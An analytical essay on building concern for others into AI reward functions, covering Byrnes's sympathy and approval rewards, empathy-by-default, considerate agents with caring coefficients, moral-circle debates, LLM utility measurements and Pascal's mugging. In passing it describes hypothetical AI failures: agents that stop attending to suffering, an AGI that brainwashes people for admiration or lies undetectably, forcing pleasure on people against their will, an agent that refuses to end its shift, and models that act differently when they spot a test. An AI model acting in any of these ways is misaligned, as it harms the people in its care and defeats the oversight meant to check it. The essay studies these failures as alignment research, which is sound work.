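| Ruth isn't thinking about him | $g = 0$ | She is doing the accounts |
| She thinks about him, but not as a person | $g = 0$ | She notices only the rash, or sees a body that reacts automatically |
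| She sees him as an enemy | $s = -1$ | He insulted a nurse, and his pain now seems deserved |
| She sees him as unimportant | $a$ is small | He is passing through and has no connection to her |
| She thinks he is doing well | $f$ is wrong | He smiles politely and says he is fine |

These five failures are more worrying than simple mistakes because sympathy reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and each failure is a way to stop the unpleasantness. Suppose Boris's pain lowers Ruth's reward by 10 points. Treating him would remove that penalty but take an hour of tiring work, worth −4. Closing his door and thinking about lunch would also remove it, and would lower her reward by only 1. Sympathy reward alone favours closing the door. She could also remove the penalty by persuading herself that he is exaggerating or that he brought the illness on himself.

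Byrnes therefore thinks the puzzle is why anyone keeps looking. Part of his answer is approval reward. If Ruth enjoys imagining herself as someone her colleagues would admire, that might add 3 points to treating Boris and subtract 3 from closing the door. Treating him would then score −1 and closing the door −4. Anxiety also pulls people's attention back to things they would rather forget, and love and a general interest in other people probably help.

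An AI with a copied sympathy reward would have the same incentive. Closing the door resembles taping a photograph over a camera lens, except that the agent controls its own attention instead of a camera. An agent that judged plans by its current beliefs would leave the door open, but Byrnes describes an agent that learns from rewards as they arrive, so each successful evasion strengthens the habit.

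Approval reward does little for beings like Clara. Byrnes observes that people judge how compassionate someone is by watching them with a suffering person. If Alice is abroad and can't help Bob, people learn almost nothing about her compassion from her failure to help. An agent that wanted people to think it kind would therefore have good reason to attend to Boris while a nurse was watching, but little reason to think about Clara at all.

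### Teddy bears and good actors

People also feel sympathy for things that don't warrant the effort, which Byrnes calls a false positive. He gives a silly example, someone who works to improve the welfare of teddy bears, and a serious one, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. Byrnes takes no position on what makes something worthy of concern, and he judges an AI's false positives against what its designers hoped for.

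The detectors in the first part of the mechanism make such errors likely because they respond to faces and voices rather than feelings. Byrnes speculates that until sometime around 1300–800 BC, realistic images set off adults' social instincts in the Near East, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues. In the clinic, a doll with a recorded cry could draw the agent's attention away from Boris, who lies silently behind a wall. The agent's concern for a faceless being that gurgles instead of speaking would depend entirely on the predictor.

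People also have some incentive to produce false positives, since sharing in an imaginary creature's joy would feel good, but Byrnes struggles to find examples. He thinks the opposite is more common, where someone with a nagging worry that insects are suffering on a huge scale may build a story to explain it, whether or not the story is true.

Because sympathy responds to how a person seems to feel, people can also exploit it. If Anna learns that groaning brings medicine, she has a reason to groan, and perhaps to let herself feel worse. Suppose she is at −5 and Boris is at −20, but she acts as if she were at −40. If arousal is equal for both, the agent would give her relief twice the priority of his, when it should get a quarter. An agent that could check her temperature would be harder to fool, but if no observation can settle a being's inner state, the agent may have only the being's outward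 behavior to go on.

Even accurate sympathy can misdirect help. An agent too eager to relieve Anna now may leave her worse off next week or give her the medicine that Boris needs. It may also give people what it would want in their place, just as Ruth, who loves visitors when she is ill, might fill Boris's room with them when he would rather sleep.

### Pleasure against people's wishes

If the agent knew exactly how everyone felt, sympathy reward would favour whatever makes people feel best, whether or not they agree to it. Byrnes's examples include slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks and putting people into machines that simulate a pleasant life. He adds that the same impulse has pushed people towards lobotomies.

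Suppose Boris refuses a sedative because he wants to be awake when his daughter arrives. He would be at −20 without it and at +10 with it. $f$ doesn't include his refusal, so sympathy reward is 30 points higher if he is sedated, less whatever distress he shows while the nurse holds him down. In people, approval reward usually outweighs sympathy reward in such cases. Ruth would hate to be the kind of doctor who drugs a patient against his will, and she can easily imagine what his daughter would think.

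*Notes on technical alignment* describes how a very powerful AI with sympathy reward and nothing to oppose it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes doesn't regard this as the worst possible future, but he doesn't want it and thinks the vast majority of people would agree.

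### Byrnes's plan for an AI

*Notes on technical alignment* is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Byrnes imagines that a team has already built an AGI that learns as the brain does but does not care about people, and that the team asks him what reward function to write. He expects even his favourite version of his plan to fail, but prefers it because the alternatives seem worse.

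The AGI would first need concepts for human emotions, labelled so that the reward function can refer to them. Byrnes leans towards letting it form these concepts by watching people, for instance on YouTube, and then having programmers search its internal activity for them. He also considers giving the AGI emotions of its own, so that it could recognise other people's by analogy. He thinks writing the concepts by hand is hopeless, because a concept of sadness consists mostly of links to sights, sounds and situations, which the AGI has to learn.

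The second ingredient is a way to make the AGI apply these concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, and a small reward for paying attention to people would discourage the AGI from ignoring them. Byrnes would limit the AGI's direct concern to people by tuning the detectors to them, and would rely on people's wishes to protect animals.

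Those thoughts then have to trigger reward. Videos can supply sympathy reward, but approval reward requires live people who react to what the AGI does. The programmers could choose whose approval matters to the AGI, which Byrnes notes parents of teenagers can't do.

Byrnes would leave out both enemy-side rewards by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". In the formula, $s$ would always be +1, so no one's pain could become attractive by this route. An AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But Byrnes notes in a footnote that it might misread spiteful people, because the fourth part of the mechanism works by briefly simulating what another person feels. It might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, unless programmers find another way round the problem.

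### Can approval hold sympathy in check?

Byrnes debates this question in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that an AGI that wants admiration will brainwash people into adoring it. He also suspects that people are honest mainly because they might get caught, and a superintelligent AI could tell lies nobody would ever detect.

The optimist replies that approval reward also produces motives that don't depend on results. Someone can try to live up to a cartoon hero without wanting to brainwash that hero. Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them. He concludes that he cares about being an honest person, and that this kind of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

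He favours starting from something the AGI already enjoys. A person who loves wine is likely to admire other wine lovers, and then to take pride in being one. Similarly, an AGI that hated confusion and delighted in understanding might come to take pride in telling people the truth. Training it directly on a supervisor's approval is riskier, because the supervisor approves answers that seem honest, and only some of them are. The villagers' silent rater had the same problem, but here it affects the agent's self-image.

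The two rewards must also be balanced. Sympathy reward overrides everything and produces the heroin drips if it is too strong, and does nothing if it is too weak. The optimist infers that some range in between must work, while the pessimist says that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. Suppose Boris refuses a sedative that would improve his mood by 30 points, and the agent's pride in respecting his refusal is worth 12. If the reward for his mood is multiplied by $k$, the agent respects his refusal only when $30k < 12$, or $k$ is below 0.4. A better drug that improved his mood by 60 would lower that limit to 0.2, so a setting that works in today's clinic could fail as soon as the AGI invents a stronger drug.

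### Whether to keep updating the reactions

The agent's learned reactions to people create a further difficulty, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If programmers keep updating these reactions with new examples labelled "in pain" and "comfortable", the labels will eventually stop matching what the programmers meant. For example, if someone invents a drug that relaxes the face without relieving pain, the labellers will mark the patients who take it as comfortable, and the agent will learn to want more patients on it.

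If the programmers stop updating instead, the rest of the agent keeps learning. Its concept of pain, which once grouped grimaces with cries, may split into a dozen narrower concepts, none of which triggers the old reaction. This is the ontological crisis de Blanc described, here affecting the link between a concept and a reward.

Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and notes that humanity faces the same choice even without AI. He tentatively prefers to keep updating, as people do, and hopes that an AGI with foresight would protect the values it considers important. He would also have the AGI think and advise before it deploys new technology, which would postpone some of the changes that make the labels misleading. But continued updating supplies few useful corrections for distant beings. Nobody can examine an alien and relabel it, as they could Anna, and the best evidence available for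 a fish may be the same behaviour that misled the labellers.

### Does empathy come by default?

This engineering may be unnecessary if an AI would develop sympathy anyway, and Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it would. An agent can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it learns a reward model that estimates the reward of new situations from familiar ones. Its world model saves space by using the same concept for similar things. Separate concepts for "my pain" and "Anna's pain" would roughly double the storage and data it needs. The agent therefore represents the two similarly, and a reward model that has learned to assign low reward to the first will tend to assign low reward to the second.

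From this, Millidge predicts that empathy should come in degrees and be strongest towards those most like oneself, as in people, who empathise less with more distantly related species. It should also be common among mammals. Rats, for example, will refuse to pull a lever for food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. Evolution would then have strengthened this basic response for offspring and allies and suppressed it for rivals. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people model themselves with circuits that evolved to model other apes, so that both uses write to "the same memory address".

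In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. Similarly, Byrnes's stomach fills when he eats tofu, but not when his friend Ahmed does. A learner that can tell these two situations apart well enough to predict the world can also learn that only one of them brings reward.

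A small calculation shows what each of them means. Suppose a learner estimates reward by adding one number for "someone is in pain" to another for who it is. At first it experiences only its own pain, with a reward of −10 each time, and it divides this equally into −5 for pain and −5 for "me". It then estimates −5 for Anna's pain, although her pain has never lowered its reward. This is Millidge's empathy by default. Now suppose the learner still has pains of its own but also watches Anna's, which bring it a reward of 0. A standard learning rule settles on about −3.3 for pain, −6.7 for "me" and +3.3 for "Anna". These numbers still add up to −10 for its own pain, but they now give 0 for Anna's.

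Byrnes accepts that the spillover happens but expects it to be brief, perhaps a moment in early childhood when a baby enjoys seeing someone else get a hug. He also accepts that the overlap between the concepts lasts, as the −3.3 does in the calculation, and thinks evolved circuits may use it.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Millidge agrees that the brain can reshape the basic response, and according to a reply under his post, people do lose a lot of empathy with experience. The remaining dispute is whether overlap alone can keep a creature caring once it has learned that other people's pain has no bad consequences for it. One commenter on Byrnes's reply suggests that the creature never learns this, because being nice to people is beneficial almost everywhere. Byrnes answers that people drop other childhood habits as soon as their situation changes. For example, he wasn't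 allowed to drive as a child, but he started without a second thought when he was old enough.

For AI, Byrnes's side has the stronger argument. Empathy that depends on confusing self with other should weaken as the agent gets better at telling them apart, and designers want agents that can tell them apart well. Millidge acknowledges that larger models might make finer distinctions as well as generalising more widely. He also says that an AI in a data centre may represent human experience quite differently from its own. By his account, then, default empathy would be least dependable for a fish or an alien, whose experiences probably resemble the AI's even less.

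### Evidence that could decide between them

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The merciful rats could have generalised from their own pain, or they could have an evolved circuit for sympathy. Mirror neurons fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. They show only that the concepts overlap, which Byrnes doesn't dispute. Millidge attributes psychopathy to a faulty reward model and points to abnormalities in the amygdala, but Byrnes places some of his predictors there too.

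A direct test would train artificial agents whose reward depends only on their own condition, in a world where they often see others get hurt and neither gain nor lose by it. Experimenters would track how negatively each agent's learned reward model scores another agent's injury. Byrnes's account predicts that a negative score appears early and then fades to zero. If it persisted in agents that could reliably tell themselves from others, and was more negative for injuries to those they represented as similar, the result would better support Millidge's theory. Millidge proposes a measurement of this kind, using test stimuli during training. Experimenters would have to ensure that helping others earned no reward, or else self-interest could explain a lasting concern.

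If artificial agents did lose their empathy, that would show that overlap isn't enough in those agents, but not that the brain contains Byrnes's circuit. To test for the circuit, he suggests finding the brain's innate face detector and tracing its signals to their targets, which should include the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. If switching off one of those targets stopped an animal from responding to a companion's distress but left its response to its own pain intact, that would be good evidence for a dedicated circuit. Byrnes doubts psychology experiments on people could settle much, because nobody knows what the subjects are thinking at a given moment and almost any result would have several explanations.

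## Setting who counts and by how much

Ruth's concern for Boris rises and falls with her opinion of him. Designers who want steadier concern can set each being's caring weight as a fixed number in the reward.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In their simplest version, the agent finishes its own job before anyone else acts, as the clinic's agent would if it worked a night shift and handed over the ward in the morning. Its reward is

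$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{during the shift} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') & \text{at handover} \end{cases}$$

The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, leading to state $s'$. Its own reward $r_1$ might be for finishing the night's paperwork quickly. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards, such as how Boris's day will go if the agent leaves the ward in state $s'$. $P(V)$ is the probability the agent gives to that function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The paper's "caring coefficients" weight the agent's own job ($\alpha_1$) and everyone else ($\alpha_2$), and the agent ignores whichever has a coefficient of 0.

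The value functions can stand for different people or for different guesses about what one person needs, so the agent doesn't have to know how many people there are. But it needs a realistic set of functions, and Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to get one.

### What a larger weight buys

In one experiment, two agents in a small grid world each have to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, and there is only one key. The agents lose a point with every step. Both work at the same time, so in this version the first agent receives a share of the second's reward throughout, multiplied by $\alpha_2$. The weight on its own reward is 1.

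| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The rewards determine the weights at which the first agent's behavior changes. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1. The first agent behaves the same at any weight between 1/90 and 1, whether 0.02 or 0.9.

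Almost all the benefit comes from the first increase in weight, which takes little from the agent's own reward, and larger weights can do harm. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues report a version where the agents take turns. A first agent with a high weight carries extra materials to the factory for the second. This lowers the first agent's reward by more than it raises the second's, so their average reward falls.

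*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives a neater example. Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. An agent that gives her a weight of 0 walks through it, and one that gives her a weight of 1 walks round. At a weight of 10, the agent also builds a fence, at a penalty of 50 points, which forces Bob to take the long way too. Alice would lose only 20 points from Bob's trespass, but the agent counts that loss as 200.

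A weight also means little until designers choose the scale it applies to. If Anna's welfare runs from 0 to 100 and Boris's from 0 to 1, equal weights leave Boris with almost no influence. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this old problem. They say adjusting the weights might correct it, but the right values may be hard to determine.

The weight also doesn't help if the agent judges other people's needs by its own. In a kitchen experiment in the same workshop paper, an agent cooks with peanuts before someone with an allergy uses the room. If it imagines itself as the next cook, it spends one step cleaning up, and the allergic cook still can't use the kitchen. If it uses the other cook's value function, it spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen.

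### Totals, worst cases and doing no harm

The sum in the formula is only one way to combine value functions. Alamdari and colleagues also consider taking the lowest value among them, and a rule that penalises harm without rewarding help:

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the agent started. Suppose the night agent can leave the ward's only heater where it is or move it to one of two other places. A third patient, Emil, has joined Anna and Boris.

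| Heater | Anna | Boris | Emil | Total | Lowest | Total, gains ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 50 | 40 | 60 | **150** | 40 | **150** |
| By the window | 80 | 30 | 75 | **185** | 30 | 140 |
| By the door | 45 | 60 | 55 | 160 | **45** | 140 |

An agent that maximises the total moves the heater to the window, although this makes Boris colder. One that maximises the lowest value moves it to the door. One that only avoids harm leaves it where it is.

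The harm-only rule suits a cleaning robot better than a care agent. If Boris is already ill when the care agent's shift starts, curing him raises his value above the baseline, which the rule doesn't reward. The rule can also fail to penalize harm if one value function covers several people, because a gain for Anna can then cancel a loss for Boris.

If the value functions are instead rival guesses about a single being, taking the lowest value makes the agent plan for the worst guess that has any probability above zero. For a fish, the agent would act on the most pessimistic theory of fish pain it had not completely ruled out.

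The version for separate individuals multiplies each one's value by a personal weight before taking the minimum, so raising someone's weight can lower their priority. Suppose Anna is at 50 and Boris at 60, both with a weight of 1. The agent helps Anna first because her value is lower. If the designers double her weight because she matters more, her weighted value becomes 100 and the agent helps Boris instead. The weight works as intended only when values are negative, as in the grid worlds, where every step carries a penalty. A safer option, mentioned in the 2024 paper, is to add up everyone's value but give larger weights to people who are worse off.

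### The agent that never hands over

The first formula counts other people's future only when the agent's shift ends, so the agent may have a reason never to end it. Suppose the ward is in such a bad state that the patients' future is worth −100, the agent loses 1 point for each further hour on duty, both weights are 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Handing over now scores $-1 + 0.9 \times (-100) = -91$. Staying on duty forever scores $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, so the agent stays.

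Alamdari and colleagues prove that every optimal policy ends with probability 1 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, every step gives the agent negative reward, and some policy always reaches an end. Under these conditions, the rewards in an endless run add up to minus infinity, which is worse than any finite penalty. But a care agent that earned positive reward for each hour of nursing would not meet these conditions, and neither would one with a discount factor below 1.

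### How large a weight has to be

Suppose the agent can earn 10 points towards its own target by burning cheap, dirty fuel in the clinic's generator, and the smoke costs each of $N$ people downwind 4 points. If its own weight is 1 and each of theirs is $w$, it rejects the fuel when

$$10 - 4Nw < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > \frac{10}{4N}$$

The threshold weight per person is 0.5 for five people and 0.0005 for 5,000, so even very slight concern for each person is enough to protect a large crowd. Almost any positive weight can be decisive if the group is large enough, even if the people in it probably don't exist.

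Discounting raises the threshold. If harm to a person counts for only a fraction $D$ of its full size, the agent rejects the fuel when $w > 10/(4ND)$. Such a discount might apply if the fuel leaves ash that does no damage until it leaks from its pit in 500 years, or if the smoke drifts 10,000 kilometres before it hurts anyone.

| Discounting rule | $D$ | Threshold, 5 people | Threshold, 5,000 people |
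|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Exponential, 1% a year for 500 years | 0.0066 | 76 | 0.076 |
| Hyperbolic, $1/(1 + 0.01t)$ after $t = 500$ years | 1/6 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Halved every 1,000 km for 10,000 km | 1/1,024 | 512 | 0.512 |

An agent with a weight of 0.6 would reject the fuel for the sake of five neighbours. Under the exponential rule, it would bury the ash unless at least 635 people would suffer from the leak.

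Designers can also discount future people without meaning to. Suppose they set $\gamma$ to 0.99 per hour because it makes training easier. A harm 1,000 hours (about six weeks) away then counts roughly 1/23,000 as much as the same harm today. This happens because the same $\gamma$ determines both how strongly the agent favors finishing paperwork sooner and how much weight it gives to harming next month's patients.

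The best reason for discounting is uncertainty, since someone might clean up the ash before it leaks. But the agent can include that possibility directly in its estimate of the harm. A 50% chance of a clean-up halves the expected harm to 2 points a person and doubles the threshold for five people to 1. The agent can update this estimate as the evidence changes, whereas a fixed discount rate would keep shrinking the harm even if the agent became certain that nobody would touch the pit. Using both would count the same doubt twice. The same is true of discounting for distance, since the agent's probabilities already reflect its ignorance about Clara.

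That leaves pure discounting, which makes a harm count for less just because it happens later. Adrià Moret, a philosopher who argues for including animals and digital minds in an AI's goals, rejects it. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* calls it widely accepted that nobody's interests matter less solely because they lie in the future. One technical argument for discounting is that Wyeth and Hutter's guarantee that a best policy exists requires the far future's effect on utility to shrink toward zero. A designer could meet that requirement with a long but finite planning horizon and count everyone within it equally.

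### The moral circle

A being the designers leave out has a weight of zero, so no number of such beings can change what the agent does. The designers therefore make a serious decision when they choose whether to give animals and digital minds weights of their own or to count them only through the concern of people who care about them.

Moret wants to change coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI do what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more and had longer to think. The standard version extrapolates only the wishes of humans who exist now, whereas Moret would include every sentient being.

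According to Moret, Yudkowsky expects that if animals ought to count, people would realize it under those ideal conditions. The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that human preferences already cover animals' wellbeing, and thinks it would be hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do. Byrnes's plan to tune an AGI's sympathy to people fits with these views.

Suppose draining a pond would give each of ten villagers 5 points and take 1 point from each of 10,000 fish. Two of the villagers care about fish, and each gives every fish a weight of 0.001. An agent that adds up the villagers' preferences counts 50 points for draining and $2 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 20$ against, so it drains the pond. If reflection persuaded four more villagers to care as much as the first two, the points against draining would rise to 60 and the agent would leave the pond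 alone. If the designers had instead given each fish a direct weight of 0.01, the fish would count for 100 points whatever the villagers thought.

Moret doubts that reflection would change enough people's minds. He asks readers to imagine extrapolating only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company building the AI. Either might care about everyone else after enough thought, but few people would accept the risk. He thinks the risk is greater for animals because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and he points to factory farming as evidence. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since most people who eat farmed meat haven't thought about it under anything like ideal conditions. But Yudkowsky's side has no direct evidence about idealised reflection either, and animals would be the ones harmed if its forecast were wrong.

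The harm could also be very large. Moret argues that non-humans could more easily than humans end up suffering in astronomical numbers, because digital minds are easy to copy, wild animals reproduce without anyone's help, and it is often unclear whether either is suffering. He would therefore count any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

Moret discusses several objections to including animals. One is that they might add violent wishes, since predators want to hunt. Moret replies that the wishes of their potential victims, especially the wish not to suffer, would outweigh these. That is plausible if the method adds up wishes by strength, though nobody knows how such an extrapolation would work for a squirrel. Another objection is that including animals would be unfair to the many people who don't want them included. Moret answers that everyone a decision affects has a claim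 to representation, and that earlier generations would have used the same argument to exclude powerless humans. Yudkowsky also points out that a list of existing humans is simpler. Moret agrees, but replies that extrapolating one person's wishes would be simpler still.

Beings who don't exist yet are a harder case for him. Like Hibbard, he wants to stop an AI from creating easily pleased minds, so he adds each being only once it exists and lets those already included decide who comes next. A child born in 2100 therefore relies on the goodwill of others until her birth, which is the position he thought unacceptable for animals. If the ash pit is already leaking by then, her wishes may be counted too late to protect her.

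Moret accepts that trying to include all sentient beings might be unwise in practice, because it could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off, and some errors in carrying it out could be worse than errors in a narrower plan. A compromise would be to give animals a small minimum weight that human preferences could raise but not lower. In the pond example, any direct weight above 0.005 per fish would have been enough.

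### Measuring the weights of a trained model

Researchers have tried to infer a large language model's caring weights from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes and had them choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

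$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap into a probability, with no gap giving 50%. Across 23 models and 500 outcomes, the choices of larger models fitted such utilities better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$.

To compare lives, they varied the number saved and fitted a curve for each group $X$:

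$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another. If two curves have $a = 1$ and one has a $b$ that is 2.3 higher, the rate is $e^{2.3}$, or about 10. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. The same model might deny preferring any country's people if asked directly.

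These rates are not quite caring weights. In the generator example, 5,000 people count a thousand times as much as five, but on a logarithmic curve each tenfold increase in the number of people adds the same amount. If a model with $a = 1$ maximised expected utility, it would choose saving 32 people for certain over a coin toss between saving 1,000 and saving one, although the coin toss would save about 500 on average.

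The study also measured discounting, but only for money. The models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models put considerable weight on the future. A designer can't infer from these choices how such a model would treat people born in 2100.

Later work found similar patterns in newer models. The blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to race, sex, religion and immigration status, with results summarised in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*. GPT-5 valued most racial groups about equally but white people only about a twentieth as much, and only Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing people equally across both race and sex. These are one blogger's results, and they don't cover countries. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become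 Incentives*, tested seven models on religions, animal species, countries and policies. Their fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking.

### Does a forced choice reveal a preference?

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that two lives matter equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they allowed indifference as an answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values, and they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

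Khan and colleagues also found that models' answers to survey questions shifted when they reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. These shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries when people answered the same survey.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings and different labels for the options, and when the question followed long stretches of software code. The two findings may be compatible. If a list includes both an asteroid disaster and a free kayak, the correlation will be high as long as the model keeps ranking the kayak higher, but the order of two closely ranked items, such as Japanese and American lives, could still change easily.

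Another difficulty is the wording of the question, which describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Suppose one observation is that doctors saved ten people from cholera in Norway, and the other is that doctors saved ten people from cholera in a country where the disease is common. The first also suggests that Norway has an outbreak, so a model could prefer the second without caring less about Norwegians.

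A neutral answer isn't conclusive either, since a model may have learned to give one whenever a question sounds like a test of prejudice. For a care agent, the model's actions matter more than its answers.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models write better when their work would help bring about an outcome they prefer. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Quality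 fell when the money would go to a plainly harmful cause.

This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as a general incentive. It is weaker evidence about an agent that hands out medicine, because that agent can favour someone without trying harder for them. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations. Advice about who should receive money is closer to the clinic's problem than the quality of an essay is.

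### Benchmarks for animals and digital minds

Several recent tests include direct questions about non-humans. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) introduced SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for durable buffalo-hide boots. More than half concern animals raised for meat. Models have to decide whether each statement is speciesist and whether it is morally wrong. They usually recognised the speciesism but rarely condemned it. Only a model that condemns every statement gets 100%, so the score measures agreement with one side of a moral dispute, and a model with ordinary views about leather would score badly.

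ANIMA, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), has 26 questions covering 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals. Its developers ran each model on the questions 30 times, which reduced the standard error for their standard model to about 0.3 percentage points. The score is therefore precise for those 26 questions, but it doesn't measure how the model would handle other questions. A companion test called MORU covers humans and digital minds. Neither test focuses on future people.

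Earlier benchmarks score what a model writes. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) criticizes them for this and instead tests models that have tools and can act. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals, and it comes closest to measuring how much weight an agent gives to another being's welfare.

A payment can be turned into a weight with the threshold formula. Suppose an agent can give up points from its own task to spare five animals a loss of 4 points each. If it pays 8 points but refuses to pay 12, its weight on each animal is between $8/20 = 0.4$ and $12/20 = 0.6$. Testers can then change one thing at a time:

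- With fifty animals, an agent that adds up welfare should pay about ten times as much. If it still stops at around 10 points, it has no constant weight per animal, and a test with five animals would be a poor guide to how it treats thousands.
- If the harm comes 100 years later and the highest price it will pay falls from 10 to 5, it is discounting at about 0.7% a year. Replacing the animals with people not yet born would give a test for future people.
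- If the agent pays just as much to protect five toy animals, it is probably responding to the wording and not to anyone's welfare.

The agent should also be able to decline to choose. The test should look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may give up more than it would on the ward.

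## Choices dominated by very numerous or very remote beings

A slight weight on each person was enough to make the agent protect 5,000 people from the generator's smoke. The same multiplication can also turn it away from people it could certainly help. Suppose the clinic's agent can spend its budget on vaccinating 1,000 people in the town, all of whom would benefit. A visitor proposes spending it instead on a project with a one-in-a-million chance of helping $10^{12}$ future beings by the same amount each. The expected number of beings helped is

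$$10^{-6} \times 10^{12} = 10^{6}$$

An agent that weights everyone equally and adds up expected welfare treats this as equivalent to helping a million beings, a thousand times as many as it could vaccinate. It therefore funds the project, which almost certainly helps nobody, instead of the town's vaccines.

The multiplication is correct, but the probability is hard to trust. If the real chance is below one in a billion, the vaccines would do more good. The agent has only this one project, and it would need to observe an enormous number of similar ones to learn whether its one-in-a-million estimates were accurate.

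### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a compact way to write huge numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

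Yudkowsky worried about AIs that judge hypotheses by their simplicity, as Hibbard's agent does when it halves a program's prior probability for every extra bit. Suppose a threat gives its number of victims in Knuth's up-arrow notation, and adding an arrow takes ten more bits. Each added arrow makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable but multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large to write out, so the expected number of deaths rises without limit. A person would dismiss the threat, but if an AI simply followed this calculation, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory solution.

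Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is

$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} - 1 = 99 \text{ happy days}$$

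and Pascal hands over the wallet. He does so because he adds up happy days without any upper limit, time discount or aversion to risk. An agent that maximises expected total welfare has the same preferences, so anyone who can type a large enough number could empty the clinic's storeroom.

One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009) notes that Pascal makes this point earlier in the conversation, when he doubts that the mugger could pay 20,000 livres, and the mugger doesn't object. The reply works if probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a rule with this effect, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". A simple version divides by $N$ the probability that one agent can decide the fate of $N$ others, so the expected number affected never gets large.

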